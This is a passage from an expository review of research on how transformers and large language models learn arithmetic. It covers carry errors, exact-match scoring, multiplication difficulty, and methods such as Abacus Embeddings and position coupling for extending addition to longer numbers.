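A chain of thought can also contain the method. A programming exercise from the University of Illinois trains a tiny language model on sums in two formats, one with only the answer and one with the column-by-column working before it. The working shows the model how to divide the sum into columns, what order to take them in and what to carry to the next column. The model still has to learn to perform each step, and may do so well enough to add numbers it has never seen, but whoever wrote the examples chose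 the steps.

A language model that can use a calculator or run code only has to recognise that a problem calls for addition, copy in the numbers and copy out the result. A correct 20-digit sum shows that the model and the tool together can add, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model itself can carry. Papailiopoulos excludes such help from AdderBoard by requiring the surrounding code to be generic, so that it would work unchanged for a different task with different parameters. For a language model, a tester can run the same problems with and without the tool and report both scores.

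Tools can also make a test more informative. If a tester stated HINT's altered definitions of subtraction and division, a model with a code tool would still have to turn them into a correct program. Its score would then depend mostly on whether it had understood the definitions, because the tool would prevent most calculation errors.

### Learning the right rule by seeing less

Built-in knowledge can be a restriction on the information available to a model, rather than knowledge of arithmetic. Yang and colleagues tested one such restriction by training two small transformers of the same design to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring gives 16, which is shortened to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The chain-of-thought model's context contains all the working so far. The recursive model opens a fresh context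 for each subproblem, containing only that subproblem, and passes back only the answer.

On new expressions like those in training, both models became almost perfect, though the recursive one needed fewer examples. Then Yang and colleagues tested them on expressions with longer working, measured against a training limit of 595 tokens:

| Length of working, relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain-of-thought model |
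|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Accuracy of around 10% is what guessing among ten digits would give. Yet the chain-of-thought design could have represented the right rule. Yang and colleagues prove that such a model can imitate the recursive one with little overhead.

To find out what it had learned instead, they planted shortcuts in the training data. In one version, a number returned deep in the working always equalled the final answer during training, but not in the test. The chain-of-thought model got 100% on problems like the training ones but 7.0% in the test, where it copied the planted number in 92.7% of its answers. The recursive model got 87.3% in the test. In another version, the answer during training depended on whether it appeared at an odd or even position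 in the text, and the chain-of-thought model followed the position in 90.3% of test cases.

The recursive model couldn't see the planted signals, so its resistance to them is unsurprising. The other model's result is more interesting, because it could have learned the right rule but learned something else. A preference for short rules helps the Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine, but it can mislead a learner here, since copying a number is simpler than calculating it. The bound on errors doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to problems drawn in the same way as the training examples.

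The restriction helps a model only on subproblems like those it has learned. The recursive model's accuracy fell on the longest working because some individual subproblems had become longer too. The restriction also requires somebody to know where each subproblem begins and ends, and what its answer depends on. In column addition, a model that was given only the two digits in a column could not determine whether to add a carry, however much it was trained.

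## What makes an arithmetic problem hard for a machine

### Five kinds of difficulty

Two 30-digit numbers and twenty 3-digit numbers both contain 60 digits, but adding them makes different demands on a learner. The first sum has thirty columns, each with two digits and an incoming carry of at most 1. The second has only three columns of digits, but the carry from one to the next can be as large as 19. A problem can get harder in at least five ways:

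| What changes | Easier | Harder | New demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 37+58 | 37,142+58,231 | More columns to match up and work through |
| Numbers to add | 37+58 | 37+58+46+29 | Larger column totals and carries |
| Carry chain | 444+555 | 445+555 | The first digit depends on the last column |
| Nesting | 2+3 | ((2+3)×4−5)×2 | Intermediate results to keep track of |
| Operation | 7+5 in base 10 | 7+5 in base 9 | A rule that conflicts with a familiar one |

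The properties that make a problem hard often change together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) varied nine properties of algebra problems. Every model's accuracy collapsed on expressions longer than 201 tokens, but the paper attributes this to nesting and long chains of steps, because an expression can hardly be that long without them. HINT's subsets also mix several demands, which is why the subset meant to be hardest turned out easier than another.

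The problems that are hard for a model may differ from those that are hard for a person. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several large language models on 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell on long numbers, as it would for people, but not steadily. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three. It splits a number into three-digit tokens from the left, so any leftover digits form a shorter token at the end. These shorter tokens seem to make it more likely to line up the wrong digits. Adding 60-digit numbers can therefore be easier for GPT-5 than adding 59-digit ones, though it wouldn't be for a person working by hand.

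### The slip model

Even a learner that knows the rule can make a slip. Suppose that a calculation has $n$ steps, such as the columns of a sum, and let $p_i$ be the probability of getting step $i$ right when all the earlier steps were right. Then

$$P(\text{all steps right}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If every step has the same probability $p$, whatever came before it, this becomes $p^n$. A small difference in $p$ matters a great deal in a long calculation:

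| Each step right | 5 steps | 35 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95.1% | 70.3% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 96.6% | 90.5% |

A learner that makes a mistake on one step in a hundred would get nearly two thirds of hundred-step sums wrong, even if it has learned the rule. At a constant error rate per step, doubling the number of steps squares the accuracy, so 70% accuracy at 35 steps becomes 49% at 70 steps.

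Barman and colleagues expect the accuracy of a system that follows a rule to decline gently as sums get longer, but this decline doesn't prove that a learner has the rule. A learner that checks only four columns for a carry would show much the same curve on random sums, since each extra column adds a roughly constant chance of a long carry. Telling the two apart requires looking at which sums are wrong, because a system that follows the rule slips on all sorts of sums, while this learner fails only on those with long carries.

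Repeated attempts can also help distinguish random slips from shortcuts. Suppose two learners each get 37% of a set of hundred-step sums right. One slips at random on 1% of steps, so in 32 attempts it will almost certainly get any given sum right at least once. The other has a shortcut that works for 37% of the sums, and after 32 attempts it will still have solved only those. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on eight models in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, using additions and multiplications of up to 10 digits in bases 7 and 10. Models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ greatly in how many problems they solved in 32 attempts. But a learner that guesses whenever it is unsure of a carry will also succeed eventually, so this test only exposes shortcuts that give the same wrong answer every time.

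The independence assumption can fail because a single misalignment can make most of an answer wrong. The error rate may also rise with the length of the problem, so that $p$ differs between short and long sums. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studies "self-conditioning", in which a model's earlier output affects its later performance, and finds that removing the earlier output reduces the effect. When a model writes an answer directly, mistakes caused by an earlier mistake can't lower an exact-match score, because the first mistake has already made the answer wrong. They matter more in written working, where the model might otherwise have recovered.

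### How exact match can turn steady progress into a jump

The same formula shows what exact match does to a model that is gradually improving. Suppose that it is learning to write 35-digit answers, and that its errors on different digits are independent:

| Digits right | Complete answers right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

Exact match can make a smooth improvement look sudden. The right-hand column alone might suggest that the model learned addition all at once, somewhere between 95% and 99%. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) describes a 2022 finding that scores on some tests, including arithmetic, jumped at particular model sizes. Exact match could have produced those jumps, though a real change in method is also possible.

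Scoring the digits separately helps tell the two apart. Ni tested GPT-5.4 on 44 kinds of number task, with problems of familiar lengths and longer ones. On the longer problems, the model got 40.2% of answers exactly right and 65.2% of digits right. If each digit had an independent 65.2% chance of being right, only about 28% of three-digit answers would be right, and far fewer long ones. The errors must therefore be concentrated in some problems or tasks, so the slip model with a single $p$ describes this average poorly.

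### Looking one digit ahead

A model that writes a sum from left to right has to predict carries it hasn't yet calculated. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that it predicts them using only the next column to the right. To write the hundreds digit, for example, it uses the tens digits of the two numbers. There is a carry if they total 10 or more and none if they total 8 or less. If they total 9, whether there is a carry depends on the units, so the model has to guess.

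In 147+255, for example, a model that writes the answer from left to right must first choose between 3 and 4 for the hundreds digit. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so the right choice depends on whether the units produce a carry. They do, because 7 and 5 make 12. That carry raises the tens to 10, which carries 1 into the hundreds and makes the answer 402.

This rarely happens when adding two numbers, because random tens digits total 9 only one time in ten. A model that guesses in those cases should get about 5% of first digits wrong. Baeumel and colleagues predict 2.6%, but they treat all 19 possible totals as equally likely. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which have about 7 billion parameters each, got between 94.6% and 98.0% of first digits right.

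Baeumel and colleagues then wrote 100 sums for each of five carry patterns. Both models got at least 99% of first digits right when the tens digits did not total 9, and between 71% and 86% when they did. The drop is strong evidence that the difficulty lies in these sums. Accuracy was still clearly better than the 50% that guessing would give, so the models must have used some information from the units.

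The heuristic gets worse with more numbers because the carries get larger. When $k$ numbers are added, for $k$ up to 10, the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to $k-1$. The lookahead is then inconclusive for $k-1$ of the ten possible last digits of the next column's total. With random digits and a fair guess,

$$P(\text{first digit wrong}) = \frac{k-1}{10} \times \frac{1}{2}$$

When numbers with random digits are added, the carry from one column changes the carry out of the next about 5% of the time for two numbers, 15% for four and 45% for ten. In 186+261+198+256, the tens digits total 28, so they carry 2 into the hundreds unless the units carry at least 2 into the tens. The hundreds digits total 6, so without the units, the hundreds digit of the answer could be 8 or 9. The units total 21 and carry 2, which brings the tens to 30, so the carry into the hundreds is 3 and the answer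 is 901.

Given one solved sum as an example, Gemma-7B got the first digit right in 98% of sums of two numbers and 91% of sums of four. The share of complete answers it got right fell further, from 98% to 54.5%. Having to anticipate carries can't be the only reason, because the model got only 73% of units digits right for four numbers, and the units digit doesn't depend on a carry. Adding four digits at once may also be hard for it.

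Llama-3-8B writes three digits in one token, so it has to work out the carries within each group before writing that group. It still had trouble with carries that started more than one column away. In 111,382+111,634, the carry into the thousands digit starts two columns to the right, in the tens, and the model often got the thousands digit wrong in such sums. Baeumel and colleagues did not test larger models, which might look further ahead.

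*The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the same weak spot in a more graded way. It adds up the columns to the right of a digit, counting the nearest in tenths, the next in hundredths, and so on. For the hundreds digit in 147+255 this gives

$$\frac{9}{10}+\frac{12}{100}=1.02$$

A column receives a carry when the digits to its right, read as decimals, add up to at least 1. In 147+252, the hundreds column receives no carry because 0.47+0.52 is 0.99. In sums of 10 and 12 digits, models made most of their errors when this value was close to a whole number. The proposed explanation is that a model estimates the value with a little noise, which sometimes pushes the estimate over the boundary. This could also explain why Mistral and Gemma did better than guessing, since 0.90 is further from 1 than 0.99 is, even though the column immediately to the right totals 9 in both cases.

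### Sums with hundreds of digits

Bie and colleagues found errors on these borderline carries in larger models too. In what they call a close-carry error, the model carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10. Close-carry errors and misaligned numbers together made up 87.9% of the mistakes by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. Claude mostly made close-carry errors, while the other two models mostly misaligned numbers.

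About one column in five is a close carry. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before its first carrying error. For several models, the counts roughly matched the slip model's predictions when each close carry was treated as a step, and Gemma 3 27B matched best. Some other models were more reliable at the last close carry than the slip model predicts.

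Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about independence. They gave models repetitive tasks of increasing length, with tools such as code turned off. Each addition involved two numbers with the same number of digits. These are the lengths at which their fitted curves for addition fall to 50%:

| Model | Digits in each number |
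|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 |
| Grok 4 | 73 |

Under the slip model, a learner that gets half of all 344-digit sums right should already get 29% of 172-digit sums wrong. But accuracy stayed closer to perfect on shorter problems and then fell more steeply. Hou and colleagues fitted it with

$$\text{accuracy} = \exp(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1})$$

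where $N$ is the length, $\beta_0$ sets the basic error rate and $\alpha$ determines how fast it grows with length. If $\alpha=1$, the error rate is constant and the formula reduces to the slip model. The data ruled this out for all 19 combinations of model and task. Three other formulas with a steeper drop fit about as well, so the evidence favours a rising error rate but not this particular equation, and Hou and colleagues leave the cause open.

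A mixture of easy and hard sums can't explain the steep drop in accuracy. If some sums had a constant low error rate and others a constant high one, the hard ones would fail first, and accuracy would then fall more slowly as the sums got longer.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bie and colleagues compared close carries within sums of similar length, typically about 75 digits, whereas Hou and colleagues compared sums of different lengths. Slips could be independent within a 75-digit sum and still be more frequent in a 300-digit one.

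If the error rate per step rises with the length of a problem, splitting long problems up should help. Under the slip model, splitting would make no difference, because two halves with accuracy $p^{n/2}$ each have a combined accuracy of $p^n$, the same as the whole problem. Hou and colleagues tested this on a task from quantum physics that involves multiplying strings of symbols. Splitting each problem in two raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 50% from about 80 symbols to 136, and splitting it in three raised it to 155. They did not repeat the test with addition.

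### Scores with and without working

How much a model reasons before it answers can matter more than which model it is. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared the settings directly, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right:

| Model and reasoning | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% |
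| GPT-5, maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% | 48.0% |

GPT-5's score of 14.2% on multiplication is therefore weak evidence that it lacked the procedure. It could evidently carry out most of the steps when it had room to write them down, as people can with paper.

More reasoning doesn't always help. Ni tested Gemini 3 on the 44 kinds of number task with little and with extensive reasoning. On longer numbers, extensive reasoning raised its exact-match score from 63.4% to 85.0%. On familiar lengths, it lowered the score from 92.5% to 86.4% while using about 21 times as many tokens per answer. With little reasoning, Gemini 3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which got 82.2% on familiar lengths and 50.0% on longer ones.

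### Why multiplication is harder

Long multiplication takes far more steps than addition. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers takes $n^2$ single-digit products, plus the additions that combine them. A model that gets 99% of steps right would get 86% of 15-digit additions right. Even if we count only the single-digit products, it would get 53% of 8-digit multiplications right and 10% of 15-digit ones. *Beyond Accuracy* reports results close to these. The strongest models it tested stayed above 50% up to 8-digit multiplication and failed at 15 digits, while addition remained manageable even with large numbers.

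Multiplying by 0 takes no effort, so *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* measures a problem's "arithmetic load" by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits. The load is 64 for 4,837×2,956 but only 16 for 4,000×2,000. Accuracy fell sharply as the load grew and was often near zero for loads above 100.

Carries are also larger in multiplication than in addition. In 99×99, the tens column totals 170 with its incoming carry and carries 17, whereas a column in the sum of two numbers never carries more than 1. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small models 16,991 multiplications and found that accuracy fell as more columns produced carries. But the errors didn't cluster near whole numbers as they do in addition. When Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against 44.4% for random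 wrong digits. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. It had apparently worked out something about the answer without getting every digit, and exact-match scoring would miss this. Models from other families did not share the odd-even pattern.

The largest models have improved quickly. *LLM Mental Math* by sanand0 (2025) is an informal test of seven multiplications, from 12×12 to 987,654,321×123,456,789, with five attempts at each. In May 2025 no model solved the hardest problem. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 attempts right. Seven problems are too few to measure general accuracy, and it is unclear from the test whether the models could use tools. The hardest problem also has such a memorable pattern that its answer may well appear in training text.

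Researchers have often seen the distance between related digits as the main obstacle. According to Ni's summary of *Faith and Fate* (2023), an early study of such problems, Dziri and colleagues found that transformers got steadily worse as chains of reasoning grew longer. The University of Chicago team gives a related explanation for why its networks failed at four-digit multiplication under standard training. According to UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a network must keep earlier results available while it produces later digits, and standard training gets stuck before the network learns to do this.

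Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the digits to be combined in multiplication are far apart because the problem is written as a single line. Wei instead arranges two binary numbers as a grid, where each cell holds the product of one digit from each number. This product is 1 if both digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. At every step the values move diagonally, so products with the same place value gather in one column, where any pair of 1s becomes a carry into the next cell. No cell needs information from beyond its immediate neighbours.

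A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits. It then solved every test problem, at lengths up to 4,096 binary digits (more than 1,200 decimal digits). Much of the method was built in, though. The grid already contained the products, and training supplied the correct next state for each step. The network had to learn how to gather the products and carry, but not how to break multiplication into those steps.

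With this layout, the first digit of a product can still depend on the last digits of both numbers, but the network doesn't have to cover that distance in one step. It took 4,106 steps for the longest numbers, whereas a transformer that writes an answer directly has a fixed number of layers for each token.

Five other networks, including transformers, learned the single step perfectly on the same grid, but when they had to repeat it, they got nothing right beyond the training lengths. The slip model would have predicted perfect answers at any length, because their single-step scores were perfect. According to Wei, the transformers failed because how they distribute attention depends on the grid's size, so a step learned on small grids goes wrong on larger ones.

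## Extending a learned rule to longer numbers

Length generalisation is the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. A network can learn a step perfectly and still fail when it must repeat it on a longer input, as the transformers on Wei's multiplication grid did. Researchers often study length generalisation with addition because longer numbers change the problem so little. Sums of two-digit numbers already contain all 200 cases of the local digit rule, so a 50-digit sum only requires applying the rule to more columns. HINT's test of large values, by contrast, also required local cases that were missing from training.

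Some decline in accuracy with length is normal, since every extra column adds another chance of a mistake. But early transformers usually failed almost as soon as the numbers got longer than those in training. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) lists four earlier attempts at addition. The most successful reached 1.5 times the training length, and the least successful did not get beyond the training length.

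### How a transformer loses its place

Like the standard network that Shintani tested, the simplest transformers have separate parameters for each position in the string. These parameters form a position embedding, a list of numbers that the network adds to its representation of the token at that position. Training never adjusts the embeddings for positions beyond the end of the longest training example.

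Longer numbers also increase the distance between the digits that must be added together. In 653+049, the 0 comes four places after the 6 it is added to. In a sum of two $n$-digit numbers written this way, matching digits are $n+1$ places apart. Training on numbers of up to 20 digits covers distances of up to 21 places, but adding 50-digit numbers requires the network to connect digits 51 places apart. People avoid this problem by writing one number under the other.

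Zhou and colleagues divide addition into finding the right digits and adding them with the carry. Adding them involves only a finite number of cases, so they expected finding the digits to be the obstacle. The mistakes support this, since networks trained on up to 10 digits and tested on 11 often used a digit next to the correct one. When the researchers put each pair of corresponding digits side by side in the input, the networks began to confuse neighbouring positions in the answer instead. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry, so carrying was not the main difficulty, although the answers were written in reverse order, which makes carries easier.

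### Numbering the digits within each number

If the networks can add digits but can't find them, it should help to mark which digits belong together. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, do this with what they call Abacus Embeddings. They write all numbers with the units first, so 47+85=132 becomes 74+58=231, and then count the digits from the start of each number:

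| Token | 7 | 4 | + | 5 | 8 | = | 2 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Position within the number | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The same, starting from 38 | 38 | 39 | 0 | 38 | 39 | 0 | 38 | 39 | 40 |

Each label in the third row selects an embedding, which the network adds to its representation of the digit. All the units digits share one label and all the tens digits another. Suppose the network has just written the 2, which has label 1. The next digit depends on the two digits with label 2, which are 4 and 8, and on the carry from the 7 and 5, which have label 1. The carry is 1, so the total is 13 and the network should write 3. In a 100-digit sum, digits with the same place value still share a label, however far apart they are.

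If the count always started from 1 and no training number had more than 20 digits, labels above 21 would never be trained. The researchers therefore start the count from a random number between 1 and 100 during training, as in the last row of the table. Answers can have 21 digits, so the labels then go up to 120. In testing, the count always starts from 1.

McLeish and colleagues trained networks for a day on one graphics processor, using 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. On longer sums, with numbers of up to 100 digits, a standard architecture with these embeddings got 92.9% right. The best version, which also runs some of its layers more than once, got 99.1%. The networks could still add 120-digit numbers, but the method can't handle numbers that need position labels not covered in training. The length of the numbers a network can add therefore depends partly on a setting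 the researchers chose.

The labels also help with longer numbers but not with longer lists. When networks sorted lists of numbers longer than those in training, they reached 69% accuracy with the labels and 55% with FIRE, a strong general-purpose method. On lists with more numbers than in training, accuracy was 10% with the labels and 21% with FIRE. The labels mark a digit's position in its number, but not the number's position in the list.

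### Coupled positions, index hints and luck

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar method in *Position Coupling*. They leave the two numbers in the usual order, pad the shorter one with zeros and reverse only the answer, so 653+49=702 becomes 653+049=2070. If the starting label is 6, the digits of both numbers get the labels 6, 7 and 8. The digits of the reversed answer get 8, 7, 6 and 5, so digits with the same place value again share a label.

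An older alternative, index hints, puts the labels into the text, so that 42+39=81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. Zhou and colleagues used these hints and then reversed the order of the digits. The network can use the letters to match digits in the same position, but it has to write the letters in its answer too, and every number takes twice as many tokens.

These were the main results of 2024:

| Method | Digits in training | Digits in test | Exact match | Runs reported |
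|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed digits with index hints | 1 to 40 | 100 | Over 98% | Best of 10 |
| Abacus Embeddings | Up to 20 | Over 20, up to 100 | 99.1% | Mean of 3 |
| Position coupling | 1 to 30 | 200 | Over 95% | Median of 8 |

The last column matters because some of these methods worked only on some attempts. A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting parameters. All ten were perfect on numbers of the training lengths, but on longer numbers, according to McLeish and colleagues, accuracy ranged across the networks from nearly perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits. Changing only the order of the training examples, or stopping the same run at a different point, also made a large difference.

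No test within the training range could have distinguished these ten networks. Their training examples fitted both a procedure that extends to 100 digits and others that don't, and which one a network learned depended on chance. A best-of-ten score shows that the method can produce a network that adds numbers longer than those it was trained on, while a median shows what to expect from a typical run.

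With position coupling, networks typically learned to add numbers much longer than those in their training data, and training on longer numbers extended that range. Cho and colleagues counted a length as solved if the median accuracy was above 95%. By that measure, networks trained on up to 10 digits could add numbers of up to 70 digits, those trained on up to 20 could add up to 135, and those trained on up to 30 could add up to 200, the longest length in that test. These networks had a single layer, and the researchers prove that a one-layer transformer with coupled positions can add numbers far longer than any it would meet in practice. A one-layer transformer with no information about positions can't solve addition.

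### What newer systems learned from

Work from 2025 and 2026 includes much longer extensions, but also a much weaker one. The systems differ in how much of the calculation their training data revealed:

| System | Longest numbers in training | Result on longer numbers | What the training data showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model imitating a Turing machine | 30 digits | 86.5% at 41 to 50 digits | Every step, written out |
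| Differentiable agent | 3 digits | No errors found up to 2,450 digits | Every symbol written and every move |
| Looped transformer that learns when to stop | 19 binary digits | 39.2% on average from 20 to 60 binary digits | Only sums and answers |
| Neural cellular automaton | 16 binary digits | 100% up to 1,000,000 binary digits | The correct next state of each cell |

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) describes training a network to write out its steps in a way that imitates one. For 4324+139, the first step is 432e+13j(1,3). The letters e and j replace the 4 and the 9, which have been added, and the brackets contain the carry, 1, and the answer so far, 3. The next step is 43c+1d(0,63). The next digits to add are always immediately to the left of the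 letters, which makes them easy for the network to locate. The network got 98% of 100-digit sums right, although results on longer numbers varied considerably with the random seed.

Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, applied the idea to 18 tasks. For each task, they wrote a program that prints its working in small steps, and each step begins by copying the values it needs. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 of these examples per task. On addition, which included some numbers with decimal points, accuracy was 97.0% at the training lengths of 10 to 30 digits, 92.5% at 31 to 40 and 86.5% at 41 to 50. If the error rate per digit were constant, 97% accuracy at 20 digits would fall to about 93% at 45. The measured 86.5% is lower, so the error rate per digit was somewhat higher for longer numbers.

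The same model did far worse when Hua and colleagues trained it with reversed digits instead. Its accuracy was only 39.5% at the training lengths and 35.0% at the longest, so most of its errors came from failing to learn the task, perhaps because of the decimal points, rather than from the extra length. With index hints, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 24.0%, which is closer to a real failure of length generalisation. Learning one task also helped little with other tasks that use the same kind of algorithm, so the model had apparently learned particular procedures rather than a general skill of following procedures.

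Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, object that training on a Turing machine's internal transitions leaves a network little to do but memorise the algorithm. Their own learner is a small network that moves around a grid, reading and writing one cell at a time. It is differentiable, which means it can be trained by the usual method of gradually adjusting parameters. It learns from what an expert program reads, what it writes and where it moves next, but has no access to the program's internal state.

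The agent learned decimal addition from 225 examples: all 100 sums of single digits, 100 sums such as 777+444 in which each number repeats one digit, and 25 random sums of numbers with up to three digits. These can't have included all 200 combinations of two digits with or without an incoming carry. In 55 of those combinations, a carry comes in and the two digits add up to 9 or less. Only the random sums could include these, with at most two each, apart from the case of an empty column that receives a carry. Yet the agent made no errors on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, where all the combinations come up many times. This is probably because it reads one cell at a time, so it has to combine the carry and the two digits in separate steps, and can reuse those steps in columns it has never seen.

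At each length, Papazov and colleagues tested ten random sums and all 100 sums of two numbers that each repeat a single digit. Ten is a small sample, but each of the longest sums took about 12 million correct operations. The repeated-digit sums matter because a network can add long random numbers correctly without having learned the rule. The Neural GPU, an earlier network, learned binary addition from about 200,000 sums without being shown any working. Its best versions handled random numbers of 2,000 digits, but every trained version failed on some highly regular sums with only a few digits.

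The looped transformers in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) had the least help, with no position labels and no working. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation on a longer sum without more parameters. When the number of loops matched the number of digits, some of the 32 runs extended well to longer sums, while the accuracy of others collapsed just beyond the training range. Letting the network learn when to stop made the runs more consistent and raised average accuracy from about 14% to 39%. Choosing the best stopping point for each sum, which requires knowing the answers, would have given 45%.

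On a task that only required copying the input, learned stopping also made the runs more alike, but it gave lower accuracy than simpler schedules. Kuo and colleagues conclude that networks can consistently learn a calculation that doesn't extend to longer inputs.

The cellular automaton had both detailed supervision and a design that suits the task. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) describes it as a network with 99 parameters that updates a row of cells, applying the same rule to each cell and its neighbours until nothing changes. Adding random million-digit binary numbers took only about 22 updates, because long carries are rare. Adding 1 to a row of a million 1s took 1,000,001 updates, because the carry had to pass through every cell.

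As with the multiplication grid, training supplied the correct next state for each cell, so the network only had to learn a small local rule. The design applies that rule to every cell and rounds each result to a definite symbol so that small errors can't build up. Once the network has learned the rule correctly, a million digits are no harder in principle than sixteen. The test confirms that the network learned the local rule, but the designer had already ensured that the rule would work on longer numbers.

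Wei concludes much more broadly that transformers fail because they violate physical principles such as locality, and that attempts to repair them stall at two or three times the training length. The 2024 results contradict the second claim, since Abacus Embeddings and position coupling had both reached at least six times the training length. Wei also holds that anything below 100% accuracy proves that a model has not learned the rule, but a person can know how to add and still occasionally forget a carry.

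### Which tasks should extend, and from what length

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, try to predict which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. They imagine an ideal learner that sees the right answers for all inputs up to length $n/2$. It picks the simplest, or nearly the simplest, transformer that fits these answers and can read inputs up to length $n$. A simple transformer has few layers, low numerical precision, small parameters and little attention between distant positions. They ask whether the chosen transformer will also be right on inputs of length $n/2$ to $n$.

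They prove that it will, once $n$ is large enough, if a single procedure can solve the task at every length while using positions only through a repeating pattern, such as odd and even places, or a fixed short distance, such as the distance to the previous token. In the proof, the preference for simplicity leaves only a finite number of candidate procedures, and each wrong one gives a wrong answer at some length. When the training inputs are long enough to reveal all those mistakes, only correct procedures remain.

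This guarantee does not cover addition in its ordinary format. Matching digits are $n+1$ places apart, which is neither a repeating pattern nor a fixed short distance. The proof concerns how much information about the first half of the input is needed to process the second half. In a permitted procedure, that information fits into a message whose length grows with $\log n$. But writing down the sum requires every digit of the first number, which takes about $3.3n$ bits. Going from 100 to 10,000 digits multiplies the information needed by 100 but only doubles the length of the message.

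This means that the ideal learner's transformers would have to keep growing in some respect, such as layers or precision, as the numbers got longer. It doesn't prove that transformers can't extend addition. The theory assumes a perfect fit to every short input and covers only networks with ordinary position embeddings or none. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) likewise describes the guarantees as depending on an idealised model of learning.

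Even so, the theory's predictions have held up well in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. Across 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 simple artificial languages, the networks handled the longer inputs on tasks inside the guaranteed class and failed on the others. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that the theory explains these differences even though transformers can in principle perform all of the tasks.

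For example, the networks could copy longer strings only if no symbol occurred twice. When every symbol is different, a network can find its place by looking for the last symbol it wrote, without counting. Index hints probably help for the same reason, since each letter occurs only once in a number.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives the first bounds on how long the training examples must be, which the guarantee leaves unspecified. A network whose output depends only on the proportions of different symbols will treat a string of 600 a's and 300 b's like a string of two a's and one b. If it is right on the short string, it will be right on the long one. In general, a network extends a task to longer inputs if, for every long input, there is a short one on which both the network and the correct procedure behave nearly as they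 do on the long one.

For idealised one-layer transformers, a sufficient training length is of the order of the larger of two quantities:

$$A = 2^{p/\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad B = \Delta^7\left(\frac{L\,\tau\,|\Sigma|^3}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the numerical precision, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between competing attention scores, and $L$ reflects the size of the parameters. $\Delta$ is the length of the repeating position pattern, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different symbols, $\tau$ is the distance that counts as nearby, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving $\varepsilon$ makes $B$ four times as large.

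The formula leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't give a specific number of digits. It also applies only to tasks in the guaranteed class, which excludes ordinary addition. Izzo and colleagues tested it on counting tasks and on predicting the next symbol, and longer training examples reduced the error on very long inputs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) considers more complex tasks and reports that no method can compute a sufficient training length for every task in C-RASP, a simple programming language that the theory uses to describe which tasks extend to longer inputs. For a version with limited precision, the bounds on that length are exponential.

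### Whose failure is it?

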